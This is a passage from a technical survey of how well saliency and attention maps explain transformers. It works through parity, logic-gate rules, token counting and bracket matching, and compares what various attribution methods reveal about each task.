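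Rajaraman and colleagues found that a single layer with k heads and no feed-forward network can compute the parity of k bits but not of k + 1. The case of one head and two bits shows why. The sign of the head's output depends on a sum F in which every term involves at most one bit, so F(00) + F(11) must equal F(01) + F(10). Parity would require both numbers on one side to be negative and neither number on the other side to be negative, so the two sides could not be equal. With k heads, F contains products of up to k terms, and each product still misses at least one of the k + 1 bits. The limit holds for any vector length and any numerical precision. In the construction that computes the parity of k bits, every head gives a 1 more weight than it would give a 0 in the same place, so the attention maps highlight the 1s.

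### Why training rarely finds parity

Training may fail to find a solution even when one exists. Chiang and Cholak trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads and the same positional encoding as their own network, but none learned parity. Many other settings also failed. To see why, they varied one weight in their solution, the one used to compute k/n, whose correct value is 1. Accuracy rose and fell rapidly as the weight moved away from 1 in either direction, because the weight scales the network's count of ones. If a string has 500 ones and the weight is 1.002, the network computes a count of 501 and gives the wrong answer.

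Hahn and Rofin proved that this fragility extends beyond one design. They studied sharpness, which measures how much a model's outputs change when every weight shifts slightly in a random direction. They showed that a transformer much wider than it is deep needs an extremely sharp solution to compute parity on long enough strings. Almost any tiny change to the weights produces a much less sensitive function. Training adjusts weights in small steps toward lower error, so little guides it toward such an isolated solution.

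In Hahn and Rofin's experiments, the sharpness of parity solutions rose steadily with length, unlike that of majority solutions. Training sometimes succeeded on these short strings, and in 39 successful runs on 25-bit strings, sharpness jumped just as the error fell to zero. The theory therefore explains why parity gets harder to learn as inputs get longer, but it doesn't show that learning it is impossible. Hahn and Rofin also note that the theory concerns very long inputs and encoders, in which every position can attend to every other. It describes the landscape of solutions, they add, and not the path that training takes through it.

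In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) proved that a transformer with random weights almost surely has, at every sufficiently long length, some strings on which flipping any one bit leaves the answer unchanged. Parity has no such strings, so the weights that compute it with a fixed margin at all lengths have zero volume among all possible weights. The theorem is about behavior as length grows without limit, so it does not rule out learning at moderate lengths. It applies equally to the function that copies the first bit, which transformers learn reliably at those lengths. In the paper's experiments, which are more relevant to practice, transformers trained on parity did not reach its pattern of sensitivity.

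The strongest evidence that training can find a one-pass solution comes from He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*. They trained four-layer transformers on parity in three ways, varying how much of the working they gave the model.

| Training signal | Accuracy on new strings |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 66% at 8 bits, 50% at longer lengths |
| Correct parity so far, at every position | at least 99.7% in 15 of 18 runs, 50% in the other three |
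| Parity so far, written out by the model before it answers | 100% at every length from 8 to 256 bits |

The models in the middle row answered in a single pass with no written steps. They succeeded because each prefix of the string gave them a separate, easier target. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified one-layer model without softmax. The model first learns a parity with written steps, and training then removes the steps from the left until the model gives the answer directly. The failure to learn parity therefore depends partly on the training data. Parity seems hard to learn from data that show only a string and its final answer.

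### Parity in language models

Large language models usually have to compute parity without this kind of help, and they do poorly when they answer immediately. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), the open model Qwen3-8B was right 49.6% of the time without written reasoning, no better than chance. With reasoning, it was right 76.5% of the time and wrote about 10,500 characters per answer. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the study's tasks reached 98.3% with about 1,700 characters.

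*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, on the parity of every short bit string in order of length. The model was right on all 30 strings of one to four bits, but it said that 11000 has an odd number of 1s. Guessing would almost never get all 30 right, so the model had learned something about parity, perhaps by memorizing short cases, but the function it computed was not parity. A saliency map of one of its correct answers could not have revealed this, because the model's function agrees with parity on all the shorter strings.

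These results suggest that language models seldom compute the parity of a long string in a single pass. Chiang and Cholak's network shows that a transformer can compute parity correctly on every input with constant attention maps, but it is not evidence that this happens often in deployed models. When a language model does get parity right on long strings, it more likely works through the bits in its written output.

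Saliency maps are better suited to parity computed in written steps. Each step combines the previous parity with the next bit, so its correct value depends on only two tokens, and a map of that step can highlight both. Hahn and Rofin proved that the sensitivity of such steps stays bounded as strings grow, and their solutions with written steps showed little sharpness even at a length of about 300. But the analyst has to map every step, because the last written parity is already the answer, and a map of the final answer alone could highlight that token and none of the original bits. When He and colleagues erased their models' written steps just before the answer, accuracy fell from 100% to between 49% and 51%.

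## Logic gates: fourteen saliency methods tested against known rules

Majority and parity are simple enough for an analyst to work out their exact maps. With most trained networks, analysts have to use approximate methods, and they rarely know which inputs the network needs. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) knew which inputs were needed because they trained networks on logical rules they chose. They added inputs that never affect the correct answer and checked whether saliency methods ranked the needed inputs above the irrelevant ones.

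### The rules and the networks

The rules combine three kinds of logic gate. An AND gate outputs "true" if all its inputs are true, an OR gate if at least one is true, and an XOR gate if exactly one is true. In most of the rules, small gates each take their own inputs and a top gate combines their outputs. One dataset, for example, consists of all 256 strings of eight bits. Two bits go to an AND gate, two to an OR gate and two to an XOR gate, while the last two have no effect. If the top gate is AND, the answer is "true" for only 24 strings.

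There are seven arrangements, and each comes with AND, OR or XOR as the top gate, which makes 21 datasets.

| Arrangements | Gates below the top gate | Values each input can take |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One AND, one OR and one XOR, with two inputs each | 2 |
| 1 | The same | 4 |
| 1 | One AND, one OR and one XOR, with three inputs each | 2 |
| 3 | Two gates of one kind (AND, OR or XOR), with two inputs each | 2 |
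| 1 | None, because the top gate reads four inputs directly | 2 |

The four-valued inputs make the rules harder. From lowest to highest, the values mean false, true, false and true, so no single threshold separates true from false.

With two inputs, this "exactly one" XOR is the same as parity. With more inputs it differs, since 111 has an odd number of 1s but more than one true input. It is also less sensitive to single-bit flips. On four bits, an average of two of the four possible flips change its output, while all four change parity. One of the 21 datasets contains four-bit parity because it feeds the outputs of two XOR gates into a third.

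Schwenke and Atzmueller trained small convolutional networks, which apply the same filters all along their input, and two-layer transformers, with four configurations of each. In half of the 336 experiments they held back 10 or 20% of the strings for testing, and in the other half they trained and tested on every string. They trained 404,880 networks in total, including those they retrained for later tests.

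About 75% of the original networks reached 100% accuracy. The main results cover only networks that did so on held-out strings. This matters because an odd-looking map might be correct if the network had learned the wrong rule.

### How often needed inputs ranked too low

The main measure starts from the smallest set of inputs that determines the gate's output. For a true AND gate, that set contains all the inputs, but for a false one, any single false input is enough. For OR, any single true input is enough if the gate is true, and all the inputs are needed if it is false. A true XOR requires all its inputs, while a false one requires two true inputs or, if none is true, all of them. A map fails on a string if a needed input scores below the highest-scoring irrelevant input. If either of two inputs would be enough, only one of them has to score high enough.

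Suppose the top gate is AND, the AND gate below it receives 11, and the OR and XOR gates both receive 10. Five inputs are needed to establish that the answer is "true": both AND inputs, the true OR input and both XOR inputs. All five have to score higher than both irrelevant inputs. A random ranking would fail on this string 95% of the time. It would fail two times in three on a string where one particular input settles the answer.

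| Method | Source of the scores | Strings on which it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients along a path from the baseline | 25% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM combined with filtered gradients | 27% |
| DeepLIFT | Differences from the baseline, passed back through the layers | 27% |
| Attention rollout | Attention weights multiplied through the layers | 29% |
| Deconvolution | Positive signals passed back through the layers | 31% |
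| Feature permutation | Output changes when an input takes values from other strings | 32% |
| LRP for transformers | Relevance propagation combined with attention | 32% |
| Attention | Attention weights | 35% |
| LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) | The output score passed back through the layers | 39% |
| KernelSHAP | Shapley values estimated from masked inputs | 40% |
| SHAP-IQ | Shapley-type scores for inputs and pairs | 45% |
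| Grad-CAM | Activations of an inner layer, weighted by gradients | 49% |
| LRP for transformers, CLS version | The same as LRP for transformers, read at a special token | 52% |
| Grad-CAM++ | A variant of Grad-CAM with different weights | 53% |

These figures favor the methods because Schwenke and Atzmueller tried three readings of negative scores and kept the one with the fewest failures for each method. Researchers disagree about whether a negative score means "irrelevant" or "important in the other direction". Small differences between methods mean little because the averages do not cover the same networks. Four of the methods work only on transformers and one only on convolutional networks.

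No method was reliable on any kind of rule, and all did poorly on XOR gates. Most also did worse when the answer needed several inputs together than when any one of several was enough, although Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ showed the opposite pattern. Surprisingly, failure rates were lower on rules that mixed all three gates, probably because many strings in those datasets have an easy answer. In the eight-bit example whose top gate is AND, a single false input to that gate settles the answer for 192 of the 256 strings.

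The best method also depended on the gates. Schwenke and Atzmueller ranked the 14 methods on several measures and averaged the ranks. Integrated Gradients ranked best for rules that combined AND and OR, attention for rules with all three gates, and feature permutation for rules with XOR alone. KernelSHAP had an average rank of 3.9 for rules with AND and OR, but 8.8 for XOR alone and 10.3 for all three.

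### Retraining on the highlighted inputs

Schwenke and Atzmueller also tested whether the high-scoring inputs were enough to recover the answer. They masked every input that scored no higher than the top irrelevant one, then trained a new network on the rest. In *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2024), a smaller study with nine datasets, they had calculated what share of the inputs an ideal map could mask without losing the answer. For two-input gates, this was at least 80% if the top gate was AND or OR, but only 40% if it was XOR.

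The new networks were often right even when the remaining inputs did not determine the answer. The average gap between their accuracy and what strict logic allowed was 22 percentage points for Integrated Gradients and 54 for Grad-CAM++. Educated guessing from the remaining inputs could explain much of this, but average gaps of 4 to 21 points remained.

The masks can supply the missing information, because the choice of inputs to hide may depend on the answer. Parity's Shapley map with a baseline of zeros is an extreme case. It is blank whenever the number of 1s is even, so this procedure would hide every input on those strings and leave the 1s visible on the others. A new network could then answer every string correctly by checking whether any input was visible. High accuracy after retraining is therefore weak evidence that a map has found the right inputs, although this leakage does not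 prove that the map is inaccurate.

### Scores for pairs of inputs

Schwenke and Atzmueller also tested whether scores on pairs of inputs would help. They averaged each method's scores over a dataset for every value at every position, and used the averages as weights in a simple classifier. They then did the same for every pair of values. Pairs should help with a two-input XOR, where a 1 in the first position is equally common with both answers, but a 1 followed by a 0 always means "true".

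With attention scores, the classifier agreed with the network on 60% of strings when it used single values and 76% when it used pairs. Agreement rose for all 14 methods, though by less than a tenth of a point for LRP for transformers. But only four of the methods produce real pair scores. For the other ten, Schwenke and Atzmueller copied the single scores, and these ten gained about 8 points on average, compared with 7 for the four with real pair scores. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from the classifier looking at pairs of values, not from what the saliency methods measured about pairs. Schwenke and Atzmueller also note that a simple explanation of an XOR with n inputs needs scores for groups of n, so pairs are not enough when n is greater than two.

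### Could an exact map pass?

An exact map can pass the ranking test for a single gate, so failures on single gates do not show a limit of saliency maps in general. With a fair-coin baseline and scores counted toward the correct answer, Shapley values give every needed input a positive score and every irrelevant input exactly 0. For a four-input XOR on 1000, the 1 scores 0.06 and each 0 scores 0.23. On 0000, every bit scores 0.06. Shapley values also pass for AND, OR and four-bit parity.

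The choice of baseline makes a large difference. If the baseline is all zeros, the Shapley map of 0000 is blank, so the needed inputs tie with the irrelevant ones. But a suitable baseline exists, so the failures on single gates mostly reflect inaccurate methods or poorly chosen baselines. A map can also pass the test without identifying the rule. Parity's fair-coin map passes, but it gives every bit the same score and does not separate 1000 from 0111.

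KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, still failed on 40% of strings. Schwenke and Atzmueller suspect that the networks' outputs are partly responsible. An irrelevant input can slightly shift a network's underlying score without ever changing the answer, and a saliency score above zero would then describe the network correctly. This explanation is most convincing where the needed inputs also have saliency scores near zero, and less so where changing a needed input reverses the answer. The small datasets may also have contributed. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, also gave irrelevant inputs fairly high importance on these datasets, and Schwenke and Atzmueller do not know why.

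Exact Shapley values can also assign zero to a needed input. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a model of two bits that outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it outputs −½ if x₂ = 0 and 1½ if x₂ = 1. On the input (1, 1), x₁ alone determines the output, yet with a fair-coin baseline x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores ¼. Setting x₁ to 1 first raises the expected output from ¾ to 1, but setting it after x₂ is set to 1 lowers the expected output from 1¼ to 1. The score for x₁ averages these two changes, which cancel.

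Létoffé and colleagues conclude that Shapley values need a different way of valuing groups of inputs, and propose one based on whether a group guarantees the answer. Their example does not fully carry over to the logic datasets. In their example, x₂ is irrelevant only to the answer being explained, while the irrelevant inputs in Schwenke and Atzmueller's datasets never affect any answer and would score 0 in an exact map.

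A model can also use an input that, on its own, carries no information about the answer. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) describes a task in which the answer depends on whether two hidden signals have the same sign. Noise distorts the measurements of both signals, and a third input contains only the noise. The best model uses this third input to cancel the distortion, so gradients and KernelSHAP give it a nonzero score. The paper counts this as an error, but an overseer who wants to know what the model uses might not. Schwenke and Atzmueller avoided the ambiguity by making all their inputs independent.

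### A visible patch and a blank map

Saliency methods can also perform poorly when the cause of an answer is in one place. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, trained an image classifier to respond to small patches. A smiley-face emoji, for example, made it label almost any picture a bullfrog. They ran 16 saliency methods on 100 images and measured each map's pixel-by-pixel distance from a correct map that was 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. Most methods produced maps that were almost always further from the correct map than a blank map was. Only occlusion's maps were often closer.

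This sounds worse than it is, because the patch covers only 64 × 64 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, or about 8%. A map that scored the whole patch at 1 and everything else at 0.1 would be easy to read, but its total error would be 4,608, compared with 4,096 for the blank map. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that a map can be informative without beating a blank one, but they also call the blank map a weak baseline, since a map that highlighted one pixel of the patch and nothing else would beat it. In a later version of the paper, they measured correlation with the correct map instead, and only occlusion consistently beat a simple edge detector.

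The patch experiment makes it harder to blame XOR gates for all the failures on the logic datasets, because a correct and useful map of the patch exists. It also suggests that the methods' rankings do not transfer well between tasks. Integrated Gradients had the fewest ranking failures on the logic datasets but was among the methods that did not often beat the blank map in the patch experiment.

### How common XOR-like rules are

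Schwenke and Atzmueller think XOR is "rather an exception" in images and text. A picture of a dog combines several parts, as in AND, and each part can look many different ways, as in OR. The presence of a dog rarely rules out a cat. If they are right, ordinary tasks resemble the rules on which Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP ranked best. The argument is plausible, but they did not measure how often such rules occur.

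*Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell, 2021) provides some indirect evidence by replacing words and phrases with likely alternatives and estimating how many separate parts of a text could change the answer. Across 15 language tasks, sensitivity was higher on GLUE, a collection of harder tasks, than on simple text classification. Easy classification is therefore further from parity than tasks that need more reasoning. But high sensitivity does not prove that a rule is XOR-like, because an AND gate with all its inputs true is also sensitive to each of them.

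XOR-like relations between a few words do occur in ordinary text. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) examines the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" changes a sentiment model's prediction from positive to negative, because "never" and "fails" cancel each other. Methods that score one word at a time give both words positive scores, which hides the cancellation. But most of the interactions that Kang and colleagues found involved fewer than five inputs, whereas parity over a whole text depends on every input.

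In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) looked for a more specific sign. A pure parity of three words has an effect only through all three together, with no separate effect from any pair or single word. In 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, they listed the strongest interactions and removed one input from each. More than 80% of the resulting smaller groups were also on the list, which suggests that pure parity is uncommon. The figure probably overstates the case because it includes single inputs, which pass automatically if the constant term is on the list. Explanations that included interactions were still about 15 to 25% more faithful to the models' outputs than single-input scores.

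Language models may also represent XORs they do not use. The forum discussion *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* describes probes that could detect XORs of apparently unrelated features in LLaMA-2-13B. Probes are simple models trained to read information from a network's internal activations. Some participants think these XORs are by-products of other computations, while others suggest that an XOR with "not" could help a model handle negation. The probes show that the information is present, but they do not test whether the model's answers depend on it.

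## Counting each token: two algorithms, the same answers

A map that ranks every needed input above every irrelevant one still may not show how the network reached its answer. For example, transformers can solve the histogram task with two different algorithms, both of which researchers understand in detail. In this task, the network reads a string of tokens and returns, at each position, how many times that position's token occurs in the whole string. For A B D D B B, the correct output is 1 3 2 2 3 3.

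In *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav used the task to illustrate RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. In *Counting in Small Transformers* (2025), Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová worked out the two algorithms and looked for them in trained networks. Their networks have one layer, one attention head and no positional encodings. The feed-forward network scores each possible count, and the count with the highest score is the answer.

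The algorithms differ in the sizes they need. The embedding size is the number of entries in a token's vector, and the hidden size is the number of ReLU units in the feed-forward network. The worked examples below use four token types, A to D.

### Relation-based counting

In relation-based counting, attention compares tokens with one another. The construction puts a start token in front of the string and gives each token type its own unit vector, orthogonal to the others. The start token's vector is the sum of these vectors. Each token in the string therefore has an attention score of 1 with the start token, 1 with every token of its own type (including itself) and 0 with every other token.

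Softmax turns scores of 1 and 0 into weights in the ratio e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1. If a token occurs k times in a string of length L, the weight it gives to the start token is

a = e / ((k + 1)e + L − k)

Each additional copy of a token takes some of the attention, so the start token's share falls. In A B D D B B, that share is 0.260 for the A, 0.224 for each D and 0.196 for each B. A single hidden unit measures how much of the start token's vector has reached each position, and the output layer converts this into a count. The embedding size must be at least the number of token types, but one hidden unit is enough.

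A network without softmax does not need the start token. Behrens and colleagues add one shared direction to every token's vector, which makes the attention score 7 for a matching token and 6 for a different one. At a B, the three Bs and three other tokens contribute 3 × 7 + 3 × 6 = 39 along the shared direction. The position's own vector adds 1 and the hidden unit subtracts 37, which leaves 3, the number of Bs. This method would not work with softmax, which makes the weights sum to one, so the shared direction would have the same size in the average whatever the string contained.

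### Inventory-based counting

The second algorithm needs no comparisons in the attention step. The head gives every position a weight of 1/L, so the average for A B D D B B is ⅙ of A's vector, ½ of B's and ⅓ of D's. This average is the same at every position.

The feed-forward network picks out the right entry using one hidden unit per token type, which takes that type's entry in the vector and subtracts 1. At a position that holds a B, the vector is the average plus B's own vector, so the B unit gets ½ + 1 − 1 = ½. The A unit gets ⅙ − 1 and the D unit ⅓ − 1, and ReLU sets both to zero. The output layer converts the ½ into 3, which works because the length is fixed at six. Both the embedding size and the hidden size must be at least the number of token types.

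Inventory-based counting also works when attention does compare tokens. Behrens and colleagues give a version with ordinary softmax attention and no start token. The table shows how the last B distributes its attention in the three hand-built softmax networks.

| Network | Start | A | B | D | D | B | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation-based | 0.196 | 0.072 | 0.196 | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.196 | 0.196 |
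| Inventory-based, fixed averaging | – | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Inventory-based, comparing tokens | – | 0.090 | 0.244 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.244 | 0.244 |

The first and third rows look alike although the algorithms differ. If an analyst drops the start token and rescales the other weights to sum to one, the two rows become identical. An analyst could easily choose to do this, because the start token is not part of the text and often receives much of the attention. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), for example, found that the start token received the most attention at every layer of five language models, and measured how widely attention spread over only the listed words.

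### What the trained networks do

Behrens and colleagues trained networks on strings of ten tokens drawn from 32 types, with embedding and hidden sizes from 1 to 128. The best network with two hidden units had an embedding size of 45 and was 99.9% accurate. Two units are too few to hold an inventory of 32 types, so the network had to compare tokens in the attention step.

In this network, the attention to the start token represents the count. It differs between tokens that occur once, three times and five times. Behrens and colleagues also tested whether the feed-forward network used this attention value. They gave the feed-forward network artificial mixtures of the start token's vector and those of two letters, and varied the start token's share. The predicted count changed with the share and depended little on which letters were in the mixture. This is much better evidence than the attention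 map alone, because it tests what the rest of the network does with the start token's contribution.

Attention does reveal the count here, but in the weight on the start token, which is not part of the text. Unlike the hand-built version, the trained network gives lower weights to tokens that match than to tokens that differ. The low weights on matching tokens leave more attention for the start token, so its share should rise with the count instead of falling. A reader who looked only at the weights on the text would probably conclude, wrongly, that each B ignores the other Bs.

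Two other trained networks counted by inventory. The first had fixed attention, with embedding and hidden sizes of 64, and was 100% accurate. On every string, each position's attention weight was about 0.16 on itself and about 0.09 on every other position. The second could compare tokens but had no start token. With both sizes at 32, it was 99.47% accurate, and its attention map highlighted matching tokens, as in the third row of the table. Behrens and colleagues fed mixtures of three letters to both networks' feed-forward layers and found that the prediction depended mainly on the share of the letter at the current position. An attention map that highlights matching tokens is therefore poor evidence for relation-based counting.

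Behrens and colleagues could not determine whether networks large enough to use either algorithm had learned one, the other, or a mixture of both.

Training can make an attention map match a known program. Weiss and colleagues did this for a harder task, in which the network outputs how many different tokens occur as often as the current one. They wrote a RASP program for the task and trained a two-layer transformer with a penalty for attention that differed from the program's. The network reached 99.9% accuracy, and its attention maps were very similar to the program's. But this only helps someone who chose the algorithm in advance and controlled the training.

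### Why input-output methods give one map

Suppose one network counts by comparing tokens and another counts by inventory, and both give the right answer for every string. Occlusion scores and Shapley values depend only on the answers, so both networks get the same map for any given baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues require this property, which they call implementation invariance, and they acknowledge that their method does not address "the logic employed by the network".

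The requirement covers only networks that give the same output for every possible input vector, and in text models most of these vectors do not correspond to any token. Two text models can therefore give the same output for every real string and still differ on the vectors between tokens. Integrated Gradients passes through those vectors when it starts from a baseline of zeros, which Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for text even though it is not a valid text input.

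The constructions of Behrens and colleagues show how much this can matter. The table gives Integrated Gradients for the count of 3 at the last B, calculated from their published weights. The first network is the relation-based one without softmax, and the second uses fixed averaging.

| Network | A | B | D | D | B | Last B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation-based | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 1.37 |
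| Inventory-based | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 2.33 |

Both rows sum to 3, apart from rounding. The maps differ, but the first gives the A nearly as much credit as a B, even though replacing the A with a C would not change the number of Bs. The credit comes from the direction that the token vectors share, which every token helps build up along the path from zero. An analyst who did not know the construction could easily mistake this credit for evidence that the network miscounts.

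### Methods that use the network's internals

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation escape implementation invariance even when two networks agree on every vector. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with two small networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks f and g always produce equal outputs. At the input (3, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), both output 1, and Integrated Gradients scores x₁ at 1.5 and x₂ at −0.5 in both. DeepLIFT gives the same scores for f, but 2 and −1 for g. It passes back differences from the baseline, which generally do not obey the chain rule. Integrated Gradients uses gradients, which do obey it, so the intermediate steps cancel out.

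The two networks differ only in where they subtract 1, which is hardly a different algorithm. A DeepLIFT map that changes from one network to another therefore shows that their wiring differs somewhere, but not whether the difference is important.

Attention maps also depend on the implementation and have the problems described above. A more informative variant, called direct feature attribution, multiplies each attention weight by how strongly that position's value vector contributes to a chosen internal feature. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) use this score to study the language model GPT-2 small and find a few features that respond to repeated words.

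Direct feature attribution distinguishes the two algorithms in the hand-built counting networks. For the last B in the relation-based softmax network, the start token contributes the most to the single hidden unit, at 0.78, compared with 0.20 for each B and 0.07 for every other token. In the network with fixed averaging, only the tokens being counted contribute to the B unit, with 0.17 from each B. However, the analyst must first choose the right hidden unit, which requires already knowing a good deal about the algorithm.

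### Explaining the number or the answer

Even a method that depends only on inputs and outputs can give very different maps of the same count. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 existing methods follow from three choices: how to remove an input, which model behavior to explain, and how to summarize each input's influence. They noted that many earlier works had discussed removal, but few had explicitly discussed which behavior to explain.

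The table shows Shapley values for the string A B D D B B, with a blank token as the baseline. The first five rows are about the number of Bs. The raw scores come from the output layer that Behrens and colleagues give for their relation-based network without softmax.

| What the map explains | A | B | D | D | B | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The number of Bs | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Whether the number of Bs is 3 | 0 | ⅓ | 0 | 0 | ⅓ | ⅓ |
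| The raw score for "3" | 0 | −0.57 | 0 | 0 | −0.57 | −0.57 |
| The score for "3" minus the score for "2" | 0 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| The score for "3" minus the score for "4" | 0 | −0.14 | 0 | 0 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| The count at the last position | −½ | 0 | −½ | −½ | 0 | −1½ |

Explaining the number gives each B a value of 1, a correct tally. Explaining the statement "the answer is 3" gives each B ⅓, because the statement becomes true only when the last B is restored. An AND rule on the three Bs would give the same values. A developer who explains a counting model's predicted class would normally get this second kind of map or one based on the raw scores.

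The raw score for "3" is the least useful choice. It falls by 0.57 with each additional B, so the map makes each B look like evidence against the correct answer. The answer is still 3 because the other numbers have lower scores at that count. Adding the same amount to every score for each B would change neither the answer nor the probabilities, but it could reverse the sign of this map. It would not affect the differences between scores, which show that each B favors "3" over "2" and "4" over "3", as it should in a count.

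The last row shows scores for the histogram task's own output, with the last B blanked along with everything else. Blanking the last B changes what is counted, since the output at a blank position is the number of blanks. The other two Bs score 0 because each raises the count of Bs if the last B is already in place and lowers the count of blanks if it is not, and these effects cancel. Keeping the last B fixed avoids the problem and gives each of the other two Bs a value of 1.

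A correct tally does not prove that the network counts. A rule that returned 3 when all three Bs were present and 0 otherwise would have the same Shapley map as the number of Bs. Occlusion distinguishes the two, because removing one B lowers the count by 1 but lowers the rule's output from 3 to 0.

### When there are more tokens than dimensions

As described so far, both algorithms need at least as many dimensions as token types, but language models often have far more token types than dimensions. Their token vectors cannot all be at right angles, so other tokens affect the count. For example, if the vectors for B and D overlapped by 0.1, the two Ds in A B D D B B would raise the inventory's estimate for B from 3 to 3.2. The output layer could still produce 3, but a map of the estimate would give each D a score of 0.1, while a map of the answer would give it 0.

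The leakage grows with the length of the string. In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) studied a related task, counting how often the last token occurs. They proved the inventory method is exact if the embedding size is at least the vocabulary size. If the vocabulary is at least twice the embedding size d, some pair of unit vectors must overlap by at least 1/√(2d − 1). For d = 64, this bound is about 0.09, so 100 copies of the wrong token can shift the count by about 9.

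Comparing tokens in the attention step reduces the leakage, because sharp attention can give non-matching tokens almost no weight. Behrens and colleagues proved that the relation-based method with softmax needs only about two more dimensions than the base-2 logarithm of the number of token types. For 32 types, seven or eight dimensions are enough. They also found trained networks with fewer than 32 dimensions that counted almost perfectly.

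Yehudai and colleagues describe a similar method in which the last token attends only to its own copies. Each of the c copies gets a weight of 1/c, and the feed-forward network has to turn 1/c back into c. They proved that, for this, the network's hidden size must grow in proportion to the length of the string. The networks of Behrens and colleagues need only one hidden unit because their output layer, which has a separate score for every possible count, grows with the length instead.

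A more general theorem in the same paper covers transformers of any depth with bounded weights. If two token vectors are almost the same, the network must give nearly equal answers for a string that repeats one token and a string that repeats the other, even when the correct counts are far apart. This is a limited obstacle, because the paper's bound on the distance between the closest vectors isn't useful until the vocabulary exceeds 2ᵈ, which is about 18 billion billion tokens at 64 dimensions.

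Yehudai and colleagues found practical evidence for a limit when they trained small transformers with embedding sizes of 16, 32 and 64 on vocabularies of up to 512 tokens. The error relative to the expected count rose steadily as the vocabulary grew, and eventually matched that of always guessing the average. Larger embeddings, more layers and more heads delayed this. Since constructions with few dimensions exist, the main difficulty seems to be learning precise enough weights.

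A one-layer network faces a firmer limit when it has to find the count of the most frequent token. It has no single token to compare with the rest, so it needs information about all the counts at once. Yehudai and colleagues proved that the embedding size, multiplied by the number of heads and the bits of numerical precision, must grow in proportion to the vocabulary size or the string length, whichever is smaller. The bound holds for any weights and any feed-forward network. A two-layer network can avoid this limit, because the first layer can count each token separately and the second can attend to the largest count. The second layer's attention map would then highlight copies of the most frequent token, but the counting would have happened in the first layer.

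## Balanced brackets: many attention patterns for one task

Bracket matching involves counting, but unlike votes, parity and token counts, it also depends on the order of the tokens. A string of brackets is balanced if every opening bracket has a closing partner of the same type and no two pairs cross, so [()] is balanced and ([)] is not. Computer scientists call a set of balanced strings a Dyck language and use it to study nesting, which also occurs in program code and in sentences with clauses inside clauses.

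### Depth, order and the stack

The nesting depth at any point is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. In the string `[()()`, the depth after each bracket is 1, 2, 1, 2, 1. The final depth doesn't depend on the order of the brackets, but balance does, even with one type of bracket, because the depth must never fall below zero. Both `()` and `)(` end at zero, but only `()` is balanced.

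Even the running tally is not enough when there are several types of bracket. The strings `([` and `[(` have the same depth at every step, but the next closing bracket must be `]` after `([` and `)` after `[(`. Programs usually handle this with a stack, a list that gains an entry when a bracket opens and loses its latest entry when a bracket closes. The depth is the length of the stack, and the latest entry determines which closing bracket may come next.

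### Two networks with different attention maps

In *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) designed a two-layer transformer that works like a stack for strings up to a fixed maximum depth. They note that clauses in natural sentences rarely nest more than three deep. The first layer attends uniformly to the string so far, counting each opening bracket as +1 and each closing one as −1, which gives the depth divided by the position's index. The feed-forward network then undoes the division and encodes the depth as an angle, so that the next layer can match equal depths. In the second layer, each position attends to the nearest opening bracket at its own depth, which is the top of the stack, so the attention map shows which bracket determines the answer.

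But a transformer can also do this task with uniform attention in both layers. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* for a network with a start token and causal masking but no positional encodings. The first layer again computes each token's depth. In the second layer, each opening bracket contributes a vector for its type and depth, and the matching closing bracket contributes the opposite vector, so each matched pair cancels and only the unmatched brackets remain.

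The table shows both networks reading `[()()` from the last bracket. Here, *a* is the vector for a square bracket at depth 1 and *b* is the vector for a round bracket at depth 2.

| | Start | [ | ( | ) | ( | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Stack-like attention | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform attention | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Value vector in the uniform network | 0 | a | b | −b | b | −b |

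The uniform average is a/6, and layer normalization removes the factor of 1/6. If the first bracket were round, a different vector would remain and the next closing bracket would have to be round too. The attention map would be the same, just as the parity network with fixed attention has the same map for every string of a given length.

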